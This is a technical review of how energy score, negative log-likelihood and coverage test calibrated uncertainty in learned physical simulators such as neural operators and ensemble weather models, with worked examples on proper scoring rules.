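# Energy Score, Negative Log-Likelihood and Coverage as Tests of Calibrated Uncertainty in Learned Physical Simulators

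## Learned simulators, their probabilistic forecasts, and the meaning of calibration

A learned simulator is a neural network trained to predict the state or evolution of a physical system in place of a numerical solver. A solver computes its answer from the governing equations, usually on a grid and often slowly. After training on solved cases or a record of past weather, the network returns an approximate answer in a small fraction of the time a solver needs. Engineers use such networks in aerodynamic design and electromagnetic simulation, and weather services run them every day.

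An approximate answer can be badly wrong without any outward sign, so many learned simulators now produce a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes for one input. Researchers commonly report three measures to test whether the stated uncertainty is credible. The energy score uses distances to compare samples from the forecast with the outcome. The negative log-likelihood depends on the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside intervals of a stated level, such as 95%. These measures can rank the same simulators differently, and interpreting a disagreement requires knowing what calibrated uncertainty means, which is not obvious for a simulator of a deterministic equation.

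### A porous medium and the atmosphere

Water seeps through sand and rock at a rate that depends on the permeability a(x), which measures how easily fluid passes through the material at point x. In a steady state, the pressure u solves −∇·(a∇u) = f, where f describes the sources of fluid, and Darcy's law gives the velocity as −a∇u. A solver divides the region into cells and solves a large system of linear equations for each new map of a. Bülte, Scholl and Kutyniok (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Operators for Functional Uncertainty Quantification*, used 10,000 solved cases on a square, with f = 1 everywhere and u = 0 along the edge. They call u the velocity, but in Darcy's law it is the pressure. Their networks take the whole map of a and return the whole map of u. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, u is a field, a physical quantity with a value in every cell, and we can treat it as a single vector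 with d = 4,096 entries.

These networks are neural operators, which map one function to another and accept different grids. Bülte and colleagues trained at 64 by 64 and tested at 128 by 128. They mainly used the Fourier neural operator, whose learned weights are attached to frequencies and so stay the same on a finer grid. Each layer takes the Fourier transform of the field, multiplies the coefficients by learned weights, transforms back, adds a linear map that acts on each cell separately, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A lifting step before these layers turns the input into a larger set of feature maps, and a recovering step after them turns the last feature maps into the answer. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, describe this three-part structure as common to most modern neural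 operators. The idea of learning the whole map predates the term "neural operator". *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Encoder-Decoder Networks for Surrogate Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) presents a network that maps permeability to pressure and two components of velocity on a fixed grid of 65 by 65 cells, after training on between 32 and 1,024 solved cases.

In weather forecasting, a learned simulator predicts how the atmosphere changes over time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one named AIFS ENS. According to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*, the model card of the version in service since 12 May 2026, it produces 51 global forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. Each forecast is a rollout, a chain of 60 steps in which the output of one step becomes the input for the next. Each is also an ensemble member, one sample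 from the predictive distribution. ECMWF reported in its newsletter that the first version had 229 million parameters and a resolution of about 30 km, and was trained on 38 years of reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model) and eight years of operational analyses. The starting state still comes from data assimilation, which combines a physical model with the latest observations. ECMWF said at the launch that the forecast itself runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a notice of 4 December, introduced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

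The porous-medium solver always returns the same u for the same a. But the input to AIFS ENS does not determine the weather that follows, because nobody knows the starting state of the atmosphere exactly.

### How a network comes to issue a distribution

The simplest way to make a network that returns one field probabilistic is to have it return two, a mean μ and a variance σ² for every cell, which together define a Gaussian. The forecast takes only one pass through the network, but the distribution in each cell is always Gaussian, which Bülte and colleagues note may not be expressive enough for every task. If the forecast also treats the cells as independent, a sample from it is the mean field with unrelated noise added in each cell, which does not resemble a real pressure field.

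Dropout switches off a random part of a network's internal units during training to guard against overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated passes over one input give different fields, and their scatter serves as the uncertainty. Song and colleagues put the usual number of passes between 10 and 1,000, which takes little compute compared with training a second network. They object to the naive version because random masking can remove features that the network needs, which shifts the average prediction and inflates the scatter. Their own variant confines the randomness to the lifting step. Lorenzon and Regazzoni (2026), in *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty*, learn the distribution of the masks together with the network.

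A Laplace approximation represents uncertainty as a distribution over the network's weights. Training ends at some weights θ̂ near a minimum of the loss, and the curvature of the loss there, given by the Hessian matrix H, measures how fast the fit worsens in each direction away from θ̂. Where the loss is flat, the data constrain the weights poorly in those directions. The approximation therefore treats the weights as Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The full matrix is impractical to compute for a large network, so practitioners often restrict the method to the last layer. The output depends linearly on that layer's weights, so a Gaussian over them gives a Gaussian over output fields. Magnani, Pförtner and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes*, obtain a similar result for a whole trained network, without retraining, by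 replacing it with its linear approximation around θ̂. Song and colleagues object that the last-layer version captures uncertainty about how to combine the learned features but not about the features themselves.

One can also train several networks from different random starting weights and use their predictions as the sample. This method, called a deep ensemble, tends to work well but requires a full training run for each member; Song and colleagues assume ten members. The 2018 porous-medium work trained 20 networks jointly, with a repulsive term in the update that kept them from converging to the same weights.

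Generative models turn random noise into samples. In *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer*, Park, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attach a diffusion model to a neural operator. In training, they mix a target x with a noise vector ε to get (1 − t)x + tε, for a random t between 0 and 1, and teach a network the velocity at which this mixture changes with t. To forecast, they start from pure noise at t = 1 and follow the learned velocity back to t = 0; a different noise vector gives a different sample. To avoid running the diffusion on the full grid, they write each field as a weighted sum of a limited number of basis fields, which the neural operator computes from the input, and run the diffusion on the weights. AIFS ENS also starts from noise but needs no gradual denoising. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes training that inserts white noise into the network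 and minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the energy score for a single number.

Only some of these methods yield a probability density for the outcome, and the negative log-likelihood needs one.

| Method | What varies between samples | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean and variance per cell | Noise added to the mean | A density, by formula |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The mask on internal units | Samples only |
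| Laplace approximation, last-layer or linearised | The weights | A Gaussian, with correlations between cells |
| Separately trained networks, one field each | The network | Samples only |
| Separately trained networks, mean and variance each | The network and the added noise | A density, as a mixture of Gaussians |
| Generative model | The input noise | Samples only, in ordinary use |

The table simplifies what happens in practice. A Gaussian over fields that is built from 128 random weights can vary in at most 128 directions, so on a grid of 4,096 cells almost every possible outcome lies outside the subspace it covers and has no density. A diffusion model on a few basis coefficients has the same problem. The usual fix is to add a little independent noise to every cell. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Encoder-Decoder Networks* does this explicitly, partly to obtain a likelihood, and sets its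 prior for a noise variance of around 10⁻⁶ because the training data come from a noise-free solver. The resulting density depends heavily on a noise term with no physical meaning. Another fix is to compute the mean and variance of the samples in each cell and treat the forecast as Gaussian. Bülte and colleagues report this kind of likelihood for all their methods and acknowledge that not all of them produce Gaussian output.

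### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasts of a single number are calibrated if, for every τ between 0 and 1, a fraction τ of outcomes fall below the forecast τ-quantile. Their 95% intervals then contain 95% of outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome.

Calibration is easy to achieve on its own. Someone who ignored the permeability map and quoted the spread of pressures over all the solved cases for every medium would give calibrated but useless forecasts. Sharpness is even easier, since any network can state a tiny variance. In 2007, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues combined the two in a principle that most of the field has adopted: maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Bülte and colleagues apply it by looking for the narrowest intervals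 that contain the stated share of true values.

Calibration on average is a weaker property than calibration for each input. Suppose that half of all test media are smooth, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, and half are rough, with standard deviation 3. An interval of ±4.93 around every prediction contains 95% of outcomes overall, but it contains practically all of them for smooth media and only 90% for rough ones. A user who works only with rough media therefore sees 10% of outcomes fall outside the interval, twice the nominal 5%. Intervals of ±1.96 for smooth media and ±5.88 for rough media contain 95% of outcomes in each group, and their average half-width is 3.92, a fifth less. This second forecast is both better calibrated within each group and sharper on average, but a check of average coverage cannot distinguish it from the first because both score 95%.

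Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, attribute much of the confusion about calibration to a failure to state what is treated as random. It could be the training data, the network's parameters or the future observation, and each choice gives a different notion of calibration. Tests of simulators usually check calibration on average over test cases. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Encoder-Decoder Networks for Surrogate Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification* uses a reliability diagram, which plots the share of test targets that fall inside the predicted p% intervals against p. A calibrated network's curve lies on the diagonal. Such counts often pool the cells of each field as well as the test cases, so an interval that is too wide in a quiet region can offset one that is too narrow at a sharp front.

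### When the solver has only one answer

For a given permeability map, the solver gives the same answer on every run, so its answer in a given cell is either always inside the stated 95% interval or always outside it. Coverage for that input and cell is 100% or 0%, never 95%. Park and colleagues treat this as a separate class of problem, in which the true distribution for each input is a point mass at the solver's answer and a perfect forecast therefore has no spread. For Song and colleagues, the ideal band is exactly as wide in each cell as the error there, so it covers 100% of cells, which is odd by the ordinary standard of calibration.

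Calibration can still be defined over a population of inputs. A trained network's error is a fixed function of the input, but if the input is drawn at random, the error is random too, and the forecast can match or fail to match its distribution. An experiment by Lorenzon and Regazzoni illustrates this. They trained a network on the noise-free function sin(3x) + 0.1·sin(30x) for x between −1 and 1, and the network was large enough to follow the slow wave but too small to follow the fast one. They report a root-mean-square error of 0.072 and a mean absolute error of 0.065. A network that fit the slow wave exactly and missed the fast one entirely would have errors of 0.1/√2 (about 0.071) and 0.2/π (about 0.064), respectively.

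Imagine that such a network states its answer as the slow wave plus or minus 0.0997. For x drawn evenly from the range, very nearly 95% of outcomes fall inside, because a sine wave spends 5% of its time within about a third of a percent of its extremes. The interval is calibrated, and yet nothing in the problem is random except the choice of x. A user whose inputs all happened to lie at the crests of the fast wave would find no outcome inside. Calibration in this sense belongs to the simulator and the population together. (The intervals in the actual experiment were rougher. On average over several stated levels, coverage missed its target by 7.7 percentage points, against 18.3 for ordinary dropout.)

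The model missed the wave because of a limit of its class, which more data would not have fixed. Uncertainty from limited data, however, can shrink as the training set grows. In another experiment, Lorenzon and Regazzoni learned equilibrium fields of the Ginzburg–Landau equation, a standard model of phase transitions, and measured spread as half the mean distance between samples. The spread was 0.161 with a quarter of the training set, 0.082 with half, 0.051 with three quarters and 0.050 with all of it. Haußmann and colleagues add two further sources of uncertainty. The first is randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which produces different networks from the same data. The second is that conditions of use may differ from those of training. Many methods then give no extra uncertainty, because they are calibrated only for inputs like those in the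 training data.

When inputs are unknown or noisy, the output can be uncertain even though the solver is deterministic. Suppose an engineer has measured the permeability at a few boreholes. Many permeability maps agree with the measurements, and each has its own pressure field, so the distribution of u given the measurements is broad. A perfect forecast from those measurements therefore has spread, which better measurements would remove but more training cases would not.

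A chaotic equation has one solution if the starting state and solver are exact, but chaos amplifies any error in either. If small differences doubled every two days, an error in the starting state would grow about 180-fold over a 15-day forecast. In a rollout, the network also adds a small error at every step, which then grows in the same way. A weather simulator therefore needs an ensemble even if one regards the atmosphere as deterministic. Because the starting state is uncertain, calibration at each input is meaningful to the extent that the input leaves the outcome undetermined.

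Lorenzon and Regazzoni explain why training with the energy score produces spread even when each training case has a single answer. The score is the mean distance from the samples to the outcome minus half the mean distance between samples. For a Gaussian forecast of one number whose centre is off by r, the score is lowest when the standard deviation s is r/√(ln 2), about 1.2 times the error, so the best s is 0 only if r = 0. When s is small compared with r, adding a little spread moves some samples towards the outcome and others away from it. The mean distance to the outcome therefore hardly changes, while the distance between samples grows in proportion to s and lowers the score. The best s is proportional to the size of the error, whatever caused the error.

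This mechanism can fail because it relies on errors on the training cases. A large network can fit those cases almost perfectly, so training drives the spread towards zero while the errors on new cases remain. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* (2026) presents a remedy in which one branch of the network learns its uncertainty in the usual way, and another branch's parameters are updated using only a separate split of the data. On a set of benchmark equations, the resulting distributions were better calibrated than those from dropout or three-network ensembles.

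### Whether the spread is epistemic uncertainty

The literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric, meaning randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could remove. For a deterministic solver with a fully specified input, the uncertainty seems to be epistemic. Song and colleagues argue that the dominant uncertainty must be epistemic because the noise is negligible, and they identify it mainly with how much the prediction varies across all the weights that the data leave plausible. This is hard to dispute as an account of where the error comes from, since there is no other source.

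Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, dispute the claim that the spread a given method reports measures this epistemic uncertainty. The standard method uses several networks, each predicting its own mean and variance. The average of the variances is taken as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means as epistemic. If all the networks are wrong in the same direction, for instance because regularisation smooths away a feature of the true function, their means agree and the epistemic figure stays small. Each network fits its variance to the residuals, so the shared error is counted as aleatoric instead. In their demonstration, a deep ensemble was trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is plenty. On the left, the ensemble missed the oscillations and reported high noise and low epistemic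 uncertainty, although the noise was low and the epistemic uncertainty high.

Their second objection is about variance. The members of an ensemble usually start from different weights but share one training set, so their disagreement reflects randomness in training but doesn't capture how the prediction would change with a different sample of solved cases.

A deterministic solver has no noise, so the whole "aleatoric" estimate is mislabelled model error. How much this matters depends on how the networks are used. Suppose a set of networks all err by 0.1, differ from one another by 0.01, and have each learned a standard deviation of 0.1. The total uncertainty is √(0.1² + 0.01²), or about 0.1, which matches the error. A test of coverage over the population could therefore pass even though the epistemic part is ten times too small. If the same networks predict single fields without a standard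 deviation, the only uncertainty estimate is the 0.01 spread between them, and a 95% interval of ±0.02 misses every time. Calibration tests check the total uncertainty, so they can detect a forecast that omits the shared error but can't show whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts are labelled correctly.

Several groups have adopted more careful wording. Park and colleagues say that leftover spread in a deterministic problem is more naturally attributed to limited data, model error or incomplete training, and call it a heuristic, qualitative indicator. They prove that, under a smoothness condition, the forecast changes only gradually with the input, but add that this is not a calibrated guarantee of epistemic uncertainty. *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates* treats the names of its two kinds of uncertainty as operational labels, defined by which data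 train which branch, and does not claim that they form a physical decomposition. Haußmann and colleagues doubt that, quantum randomness aside, the division is absolute even in principle. A die roll is random in a model that ignores the die's motion but deterministic in one that tracks it. The same applies to a flow whose fine structure is smaller than the grid.

Lorenzon and Regazzoni hold that spread should count as a signal of epistemic uncertainty only if it passes three tests: it should shrink with more data, persist when the model class is too small, and be largest where the errors are largest. This seems the most defensible position at present, though it leaves much unresolved. In their Ginzburg–Landau figures, the spread barely changed between three quarters of the data and all of it, and the total spread alone can't show whether what remains comes from the architecture, the training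 or information still missing from the data. That question has to be answered when deciding whether to run the solver another thousand times, but not when deciding only whether to rely on a 95% interval.

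## Proper scoring rules

The energy score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) each turn a forecast and an outcome into one number, and researchers compare simulators by averaging that number over test cases. This comparison is meaningful only if the score is proper, meaning that a network cannot lower its expected score by predicting a distribution other than the true one. Both scores are proper, but some measures that look equally reasonable are not.

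### Propriety and strict propriety

A scoring rule is a function S(F, y) that takes a predictive distribution F and an outcome y and returns a number, with lower numbers for better forecasts. If the outcome Y has the distribution G, the expected score S(F, G) is the mean of S(F, Y) over all the values that Y can take. The rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

which means that no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G.

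Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows G cannot lower their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the rule is strictly proper, reporting any distribution other than G raises the expected score. The inequality concerns only distributions, so it also applies to a network when G is the distribution of the data. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) states explicitly that a fitted model reaches the best expected score if and only if its distribution matches the data distribution.

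A simulator's training set usually contains only one outcome per input, so nobody can compare the forecast for that input with a histogram of outcomes. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) describes the purpose of scoring rules as judging a forecast against a distribution observed only through a single sample. Averaging the score over inputs makes this possible. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove that the expected value of a strictly proper score over random inputs and outcomes is lowest exactly when the forecast equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given the input, for almost every input.

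### From rain forecasts to fields

Meteorologists faced the problem of misreporting early. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed scoring a stated probability p for an event, such as rain, by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. In 1952, I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, which is the NLL. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. Matheson and Winkler introduced the CRPS in 1976. It is the Brier score for the event that a number falls below a threshold, integrated over all thresholds.

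Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Gneiting and Raftery's report, published as a journal article in 2007, became the standard reference. It characterised proper rules for outcomes of any kind and introduced the energy score as a generalisation of the CRPS. Recent papers on learned simulators still use its definitions. One of them, *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), warns that a CRPS averaged over locations, times and variables is proper for the distribution of each component separately, but not for their joint distribution. Two forecasts with the same distribution for each component get the same average CRPS, even if one has realistic correlations between components and the other has none.

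| Score for a field | Status | What a forecast must match to reach the lowest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score of the whole field | Strictly proper, for distributions with a finite mean | The full distribution |
| NLL of the whole field | Strictly proper, for distributions with a density | The full distribution |
| CRPS averaged over cells | Proper | The distribution in each cell |
| Gaussian NLL from each cell's mean and variance | Proper | The mean and variance in each cell |
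| Squared error of the forecast's mean | Proper | The mean in each cell |
| Squared error plus stated variance | Improper | The mean in each cell, with a stated variance of zero |

Coverage is not in the table because a good value is one close to the nominal level, not a low one.

### How an improper score fails

The last score in the table seems sensible, since it penalises both error and vagueness. Gneiting and Raftery discuss it because statisticians had used it to choose between models. Suppose that the true distribution in a cell has mean m and variance s², and the forecast states mean μ and variance v. The expected score is

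(μ − m)² + s² + v.

The expected score is lowest when μ = m and v = 0, whatever the true variance. If the true standard deviation is 3, a forecast with the correct mean and variance has an expected score of 9 + 9 = 18, while one with the correct mean and zero variance has an expected score of 9. A network trained on this score would therefore learn to predict zero variance.

The mean squared error of individual ensemble members equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so ranking simulators by it favours ensembles with no spread. Using plain distance instead of squared distance has the same problem, because the best forecast is then a point mass at the median. The energy score avoids this by subtracting half the mean distance between members.

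Gneiting and Raftery also show the failure on real forecasts. They used 16,015 records of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each with a 48-hour forecast from a five-member ensemble. The ensemble was overconfident: the root-mean-square error of its mean was 3.30 millibars, but its typical standard deviation was only 2.13. They replaced each ensemble with a Gaussian that had the same mean and r times the standard deviation, and looked for the r that gave the best average score. The best r was above 1 under four proper scores, as it should be for an overconfident ensemble. Under the linear score, which is the forecast density at the outcome, the best r was 0.05, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars for errors that were typically over 3. Under a similar score, the probability the forecast assigned to values within 1 millibar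 of the outcome, it was 0.02.

A proper score can become improper when it is rescaled. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, although Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

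### Entropy and divergence

For any proper rule, the expected score splits into two parts:

S(F, G) = H(G) + d(F, G).

The entropy H(G) = S(G, G) is the expected score of the true distribution G. The divergence d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G) is the extra expected penalty for forecasting F when the truth is G. A score is proper if the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only when F = G.

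For the NLL, let f and g be the densities of F and G. The expected score is −∫ g log f, the entropy is the Shannon entropy −∫ g log g, and their difference is ∫ g log(g/f), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of G from F. The divergence cannot be negative because the logarithm is concave, so the mean of log(f/g) under G is at most the logarithm of the mean of f/g, which is at most log 1 = 0.

For the energy score, let X and X′ be independent samples from the forecast, and Y and Y′ independent samples from the truth. The expected score is E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖. Setting F = G gives the entropy, ½E‖Y − Y′‖, and subtracting it leaves

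d(F, G) = E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖.

This is half the energy distance between the two distributions. For a single predicted number, half the energy distance equals the integral of the squared difference between their cumulative distribution functions, so it is zero only if the two functions are the same.

The two divergences penalize errors in spread differently. If the truth and the forecast are Gaussian with the same mean, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.32 when the truth has standard deviation 1 and the forecast 2, and 0.81 when the two are swapped. The NLL therefore penalizes understating this spread more than overstating it by the same factor. Half the energy distance is 0.09 in both cases because it is symmetric in forecast and truth. It also has the units of the predicted quantity, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence is dimensionless.

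It is hard to judge a forecast's quality from its score alone, because every expected score includes the entropy of the truth. A simulator of a turbulent flow may score worse than a simulator of a smooth one only because turbulent flows are harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from the same set of situations.

When a deterministic solver's input is fully specified, the true distribution is a point mass. Its energy-score entropy is zero, so the whole score is divergence and a perfect forecast scores zero. The NLL has no lower bound, because a Gaussian centred on the solver's answer has an NLL of log(s√(2π)), which falls without limit as its standard deviation s shrinks. The true distribution has no density, so it lies outside the class of forecasts for which the NLL is strictly proper.

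### Miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average score can also be split to separate calibration from informativeness. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives this split for any strictly proper score when the outcome has finitely many possible values. The test cases are grouped by forecast, and C denotes the distribution of outcomes in the group that received the forecast F. Calibration in this strong sense means that C = F in every group. Within a group, the expected score is H(C) + d(F, C), by the identity above.

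Now let Ḡ be the distribution of outcomes over all cases together, which meteorologists call the climatology. Someone who issued Ḡ every time would have an average score of H(Ḡ). By the same identity, that score also equals the average of H(C) + d(Ḡ, C) over the groups. The average of H(C) is therefore H(Ḡ) minus the average of d(Ḡ, C), and substituting this gives

average score = H(Ḡ) − average of d(Ḡ, C) + average of d(F, C).

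H(Ḡ) is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which is the same for every forecaster. The average of d(Ḡ, C) is the resolution, which measures how far the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes and lowers the score. The average of d(F, C) is the miscalibration, which raises the score.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which an event has probability 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the other half. A forecaster who always states 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. The table compares this forecaster with one who states the true probabilities and one who exaggerates them to 0.99 and 0.01.

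| Stated probabilities | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 always | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.008 | 0.098 |

The exaggerating forecaster is badly overconfident, since events given a 1% chance happen 10% of the time. Yet this forecaster scores much better than the calibrated one who always states 0.5. The three rank in the same order on the NLL, at 0.69, 0.33 and 0.47. A low score therefore does not imply calibration, and a simulator may beat its rivals on the energy score or the NLL because its predictions are more accurate, even though its stated uncertainty is worse.

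Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also use the split to show that recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities after training, can remove miscalibration but can't restore information the forecast has lost. In the earlier example of smooth and rough porous media, with error standard deviations of 1 and 3, a forecast that uses the same mixture of the two error distributions for every medium is calibrated on average and has an expected CRPS of 1.195. A forecast that gives each medium its own distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.128. A strictly proper score therefore distinguishes the two forecasts, while average coverage doesn't. Recalibrating the mixture can't close the gap, because the mixture is the same for both kinds of medium.

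Combining models can improve one component of the score while worsening the other. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that averaging several classifiers can improve a proper score but make calibration worse, and that an average of perfectly calibrated classifiers is generally not calibrated. A deep ensemble may therefore need a separate calibration check even if it scores better than its members.

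The components are harder to estimate than to define. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the split is useful only if several cases share the same forecast. If every forecast is different, each group contains a single outcome, the resolution cancels the uncertainty, and the miscalibration equals the whole score. This happens with simulators that predict fields, because they almost never issue the same field distribution twice. For yes-or-no events, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) avoids the problem by recalibrating the forecasts and taking the resulting drop in average score as the miscalibration. No equally simple procedure exists for a field with thousands of cells, which is a good reason to report coverage alongside a score.

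### What propriety does not guarantee

A proper score guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It guarantees little about how two imperfect forecasts rank, and practically every learned simulator is imperfect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence and the energy distance are both zero when the forecast matches the true distribution, but they grow differently as the forecast departs from it, so the NLL and the energy score can rank the same two simulators in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this conflict can persist even with infinitely many test cases. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, add that there is no general guarantee about ranking even for forecasts close to the optimum, and that in practice nobody knows whether a forecast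 has reached it. They recommend using several scores.

Proper scores agree on how to rank some imperfect forecasts. Bröcker shows that if two forecasts are both calibrated and one contains all the information in the other, the better-informed forecast scores at least as well under every proper rule. If either is miscalibrated, or if each contains information that the other lacks, the order can depend on the rule. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests cases where the correct order is clear, using five synthetic forecasters. Three state the correct distribution given low, moderate or high information. The other two have high information, but one is systematically pessimistic and the other systematically optimistic. The CRPS and the NLL both rank the correct high-information forecaster first and order the three correct forecasters by how much information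 they have. The improper linear score ranks the pessimistic forecaster first.

The choice of rule also affects training, because a network can only produce some distributions. If the true distribution is among them, every strictly proper score has its minimum there, but otherwise different scores may have different minima. In Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts, the only free parameter was the factor r. The CRPS and the NLL are both strictly proper, but the CRPS was best at r = 1.62 and the NLL at r = 2.41. The 50% intervals had the correct coverage at r = 1.78, and the 90% intervals at r = 2.11. Tuning r by the CRPS would therefore have made both intervals too narrow, and tuning it by the NLL would have made both too wide. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high value for the NLL to cases where the ensemble members almost coincided, which the NLL penalises heavily unless r is large.

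The NLL can favour a narrower forecast than the energy score does. For the Gaussian discussed earlier, whose centre misses a deterministic answer, the NLL is lowest when the standard deviation equals the error, while the energy score is lowest at a larger standard deviation.

A good average score is also weak evidence that a forecast handles rare extremes correctly. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2019 result by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions on the scoring rule, every distribution of a single number has another distribution arbitrarily close to it in divergence but with a different tail. An engineer who needs the probability of an exceptional pressure therefore cannot infer from a near-optimal score that the forecast has the right tail.

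Finally, the guarantee applies to expected scores, so a worse forecast can score better on a finite test set. Suppose the truth is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and a forecast has the right mean but half the right standard deviation. Its NLL is on average 0.81 worse than the true distribution's. On a single test case, however, its NLL is better whenever the outcome lies within 0.68 of the mean, which happens about half the time. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) compares proper rules by the number of past forecasts required to identify the perfect forecaster with a given probability.

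## The energy score

For a predictive distribution F and an outcome y, the energy score is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are independent draws from F, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all d entries of the field. The first term is the average distance from a forecast draw to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, so it measures the forecast's spread. If the factor were 1 instead of ½, a forecaster could lower the score without limit by adding spread.

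Averages over a simulator's M members replace the expectations. Suppose the outcome is a pressure of 10 in one cell and 20 in another, and three members predict (13, 20), (10, 24) and (13, 24). Their distances from the outcome are 3, 4 and √(3² + 4²) = 5, with a mean of 4. The distances between members are 5 for the first and second, 4 for the first and third, and 3 for the second and third, also with a mean of 4. The energy score is 4 − ½ · 4 = 2.

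This calculation averages over pairs of distinct members, which is the fair estimator that Bülte and colleagues use. Some authors also count each member's zero distance from itself, which makes the mean distance between members 24/9 and the score 2.67. The gap between the two versions shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

If all three members had predicted their average, (12, 22.67), the score would have been 3.33, the distance from that point to the outcome. The spread lowers the score here because it is similar in size to the error.

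### One variable, or no spread

For a single number, the energy score is the CRPS, the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. To see why the two forms agree, note that |a − b| is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separate a from b. Let F(t) be the forecast probability of a value of at most t, and let H(t) be 1 if y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The threshold t separates a draw from the outcome with probability F(1 − H) + H(1 − F), and separates two draws with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second from the first leaves F² − 2FH + H, which equals (F − H)² because H is either 0 or 1. Hence

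CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt.

Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form for a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function,

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

An outcome exactly at the mean scores 0.23σ. Far from the mean, the score is very nearly |y − μ| − 0.56σ, so it grows only linearly with the outcome's distance from the mean.

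If a forecast has no spread, the second term of the energy score is zero and the first is the distance from the prediction to the outcome. When the outcome is a single number, this distance is the absolute error. The energy score therefore puts deterministic and probabilistic simulators on the same scale, which *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) presents as a practical advantage.

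The energy score puts probabilistic and deterministic simulators on the same scale, but if the truth is Gaussian, a probabilistic simulator can score 29% lower without predicting the mean any better. This is because the difference between two independent outcomes has the same distribution as √2 times an outcome's deviation from the mean. A perfect probabilistic forecast therefore has an expected score of 1/√2, or 0.71, times that of a deterministic forecast of the exact mean, in any number of dimensions.

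Bülte and colleagues report results close to this ratio for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic and used to model flame fronts. Their deterministic network scored 0.903. A network trained on the energy score to predict a Gaussian in each cell scored 0.608, but its mean prediction still had an error of 0.864, so most of the improvement came from a spread of about the right size.

### Other exponents, and forecasts of whole functions

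Gneiting and Raftery define the score with a general exponent β:

ES_β(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β.

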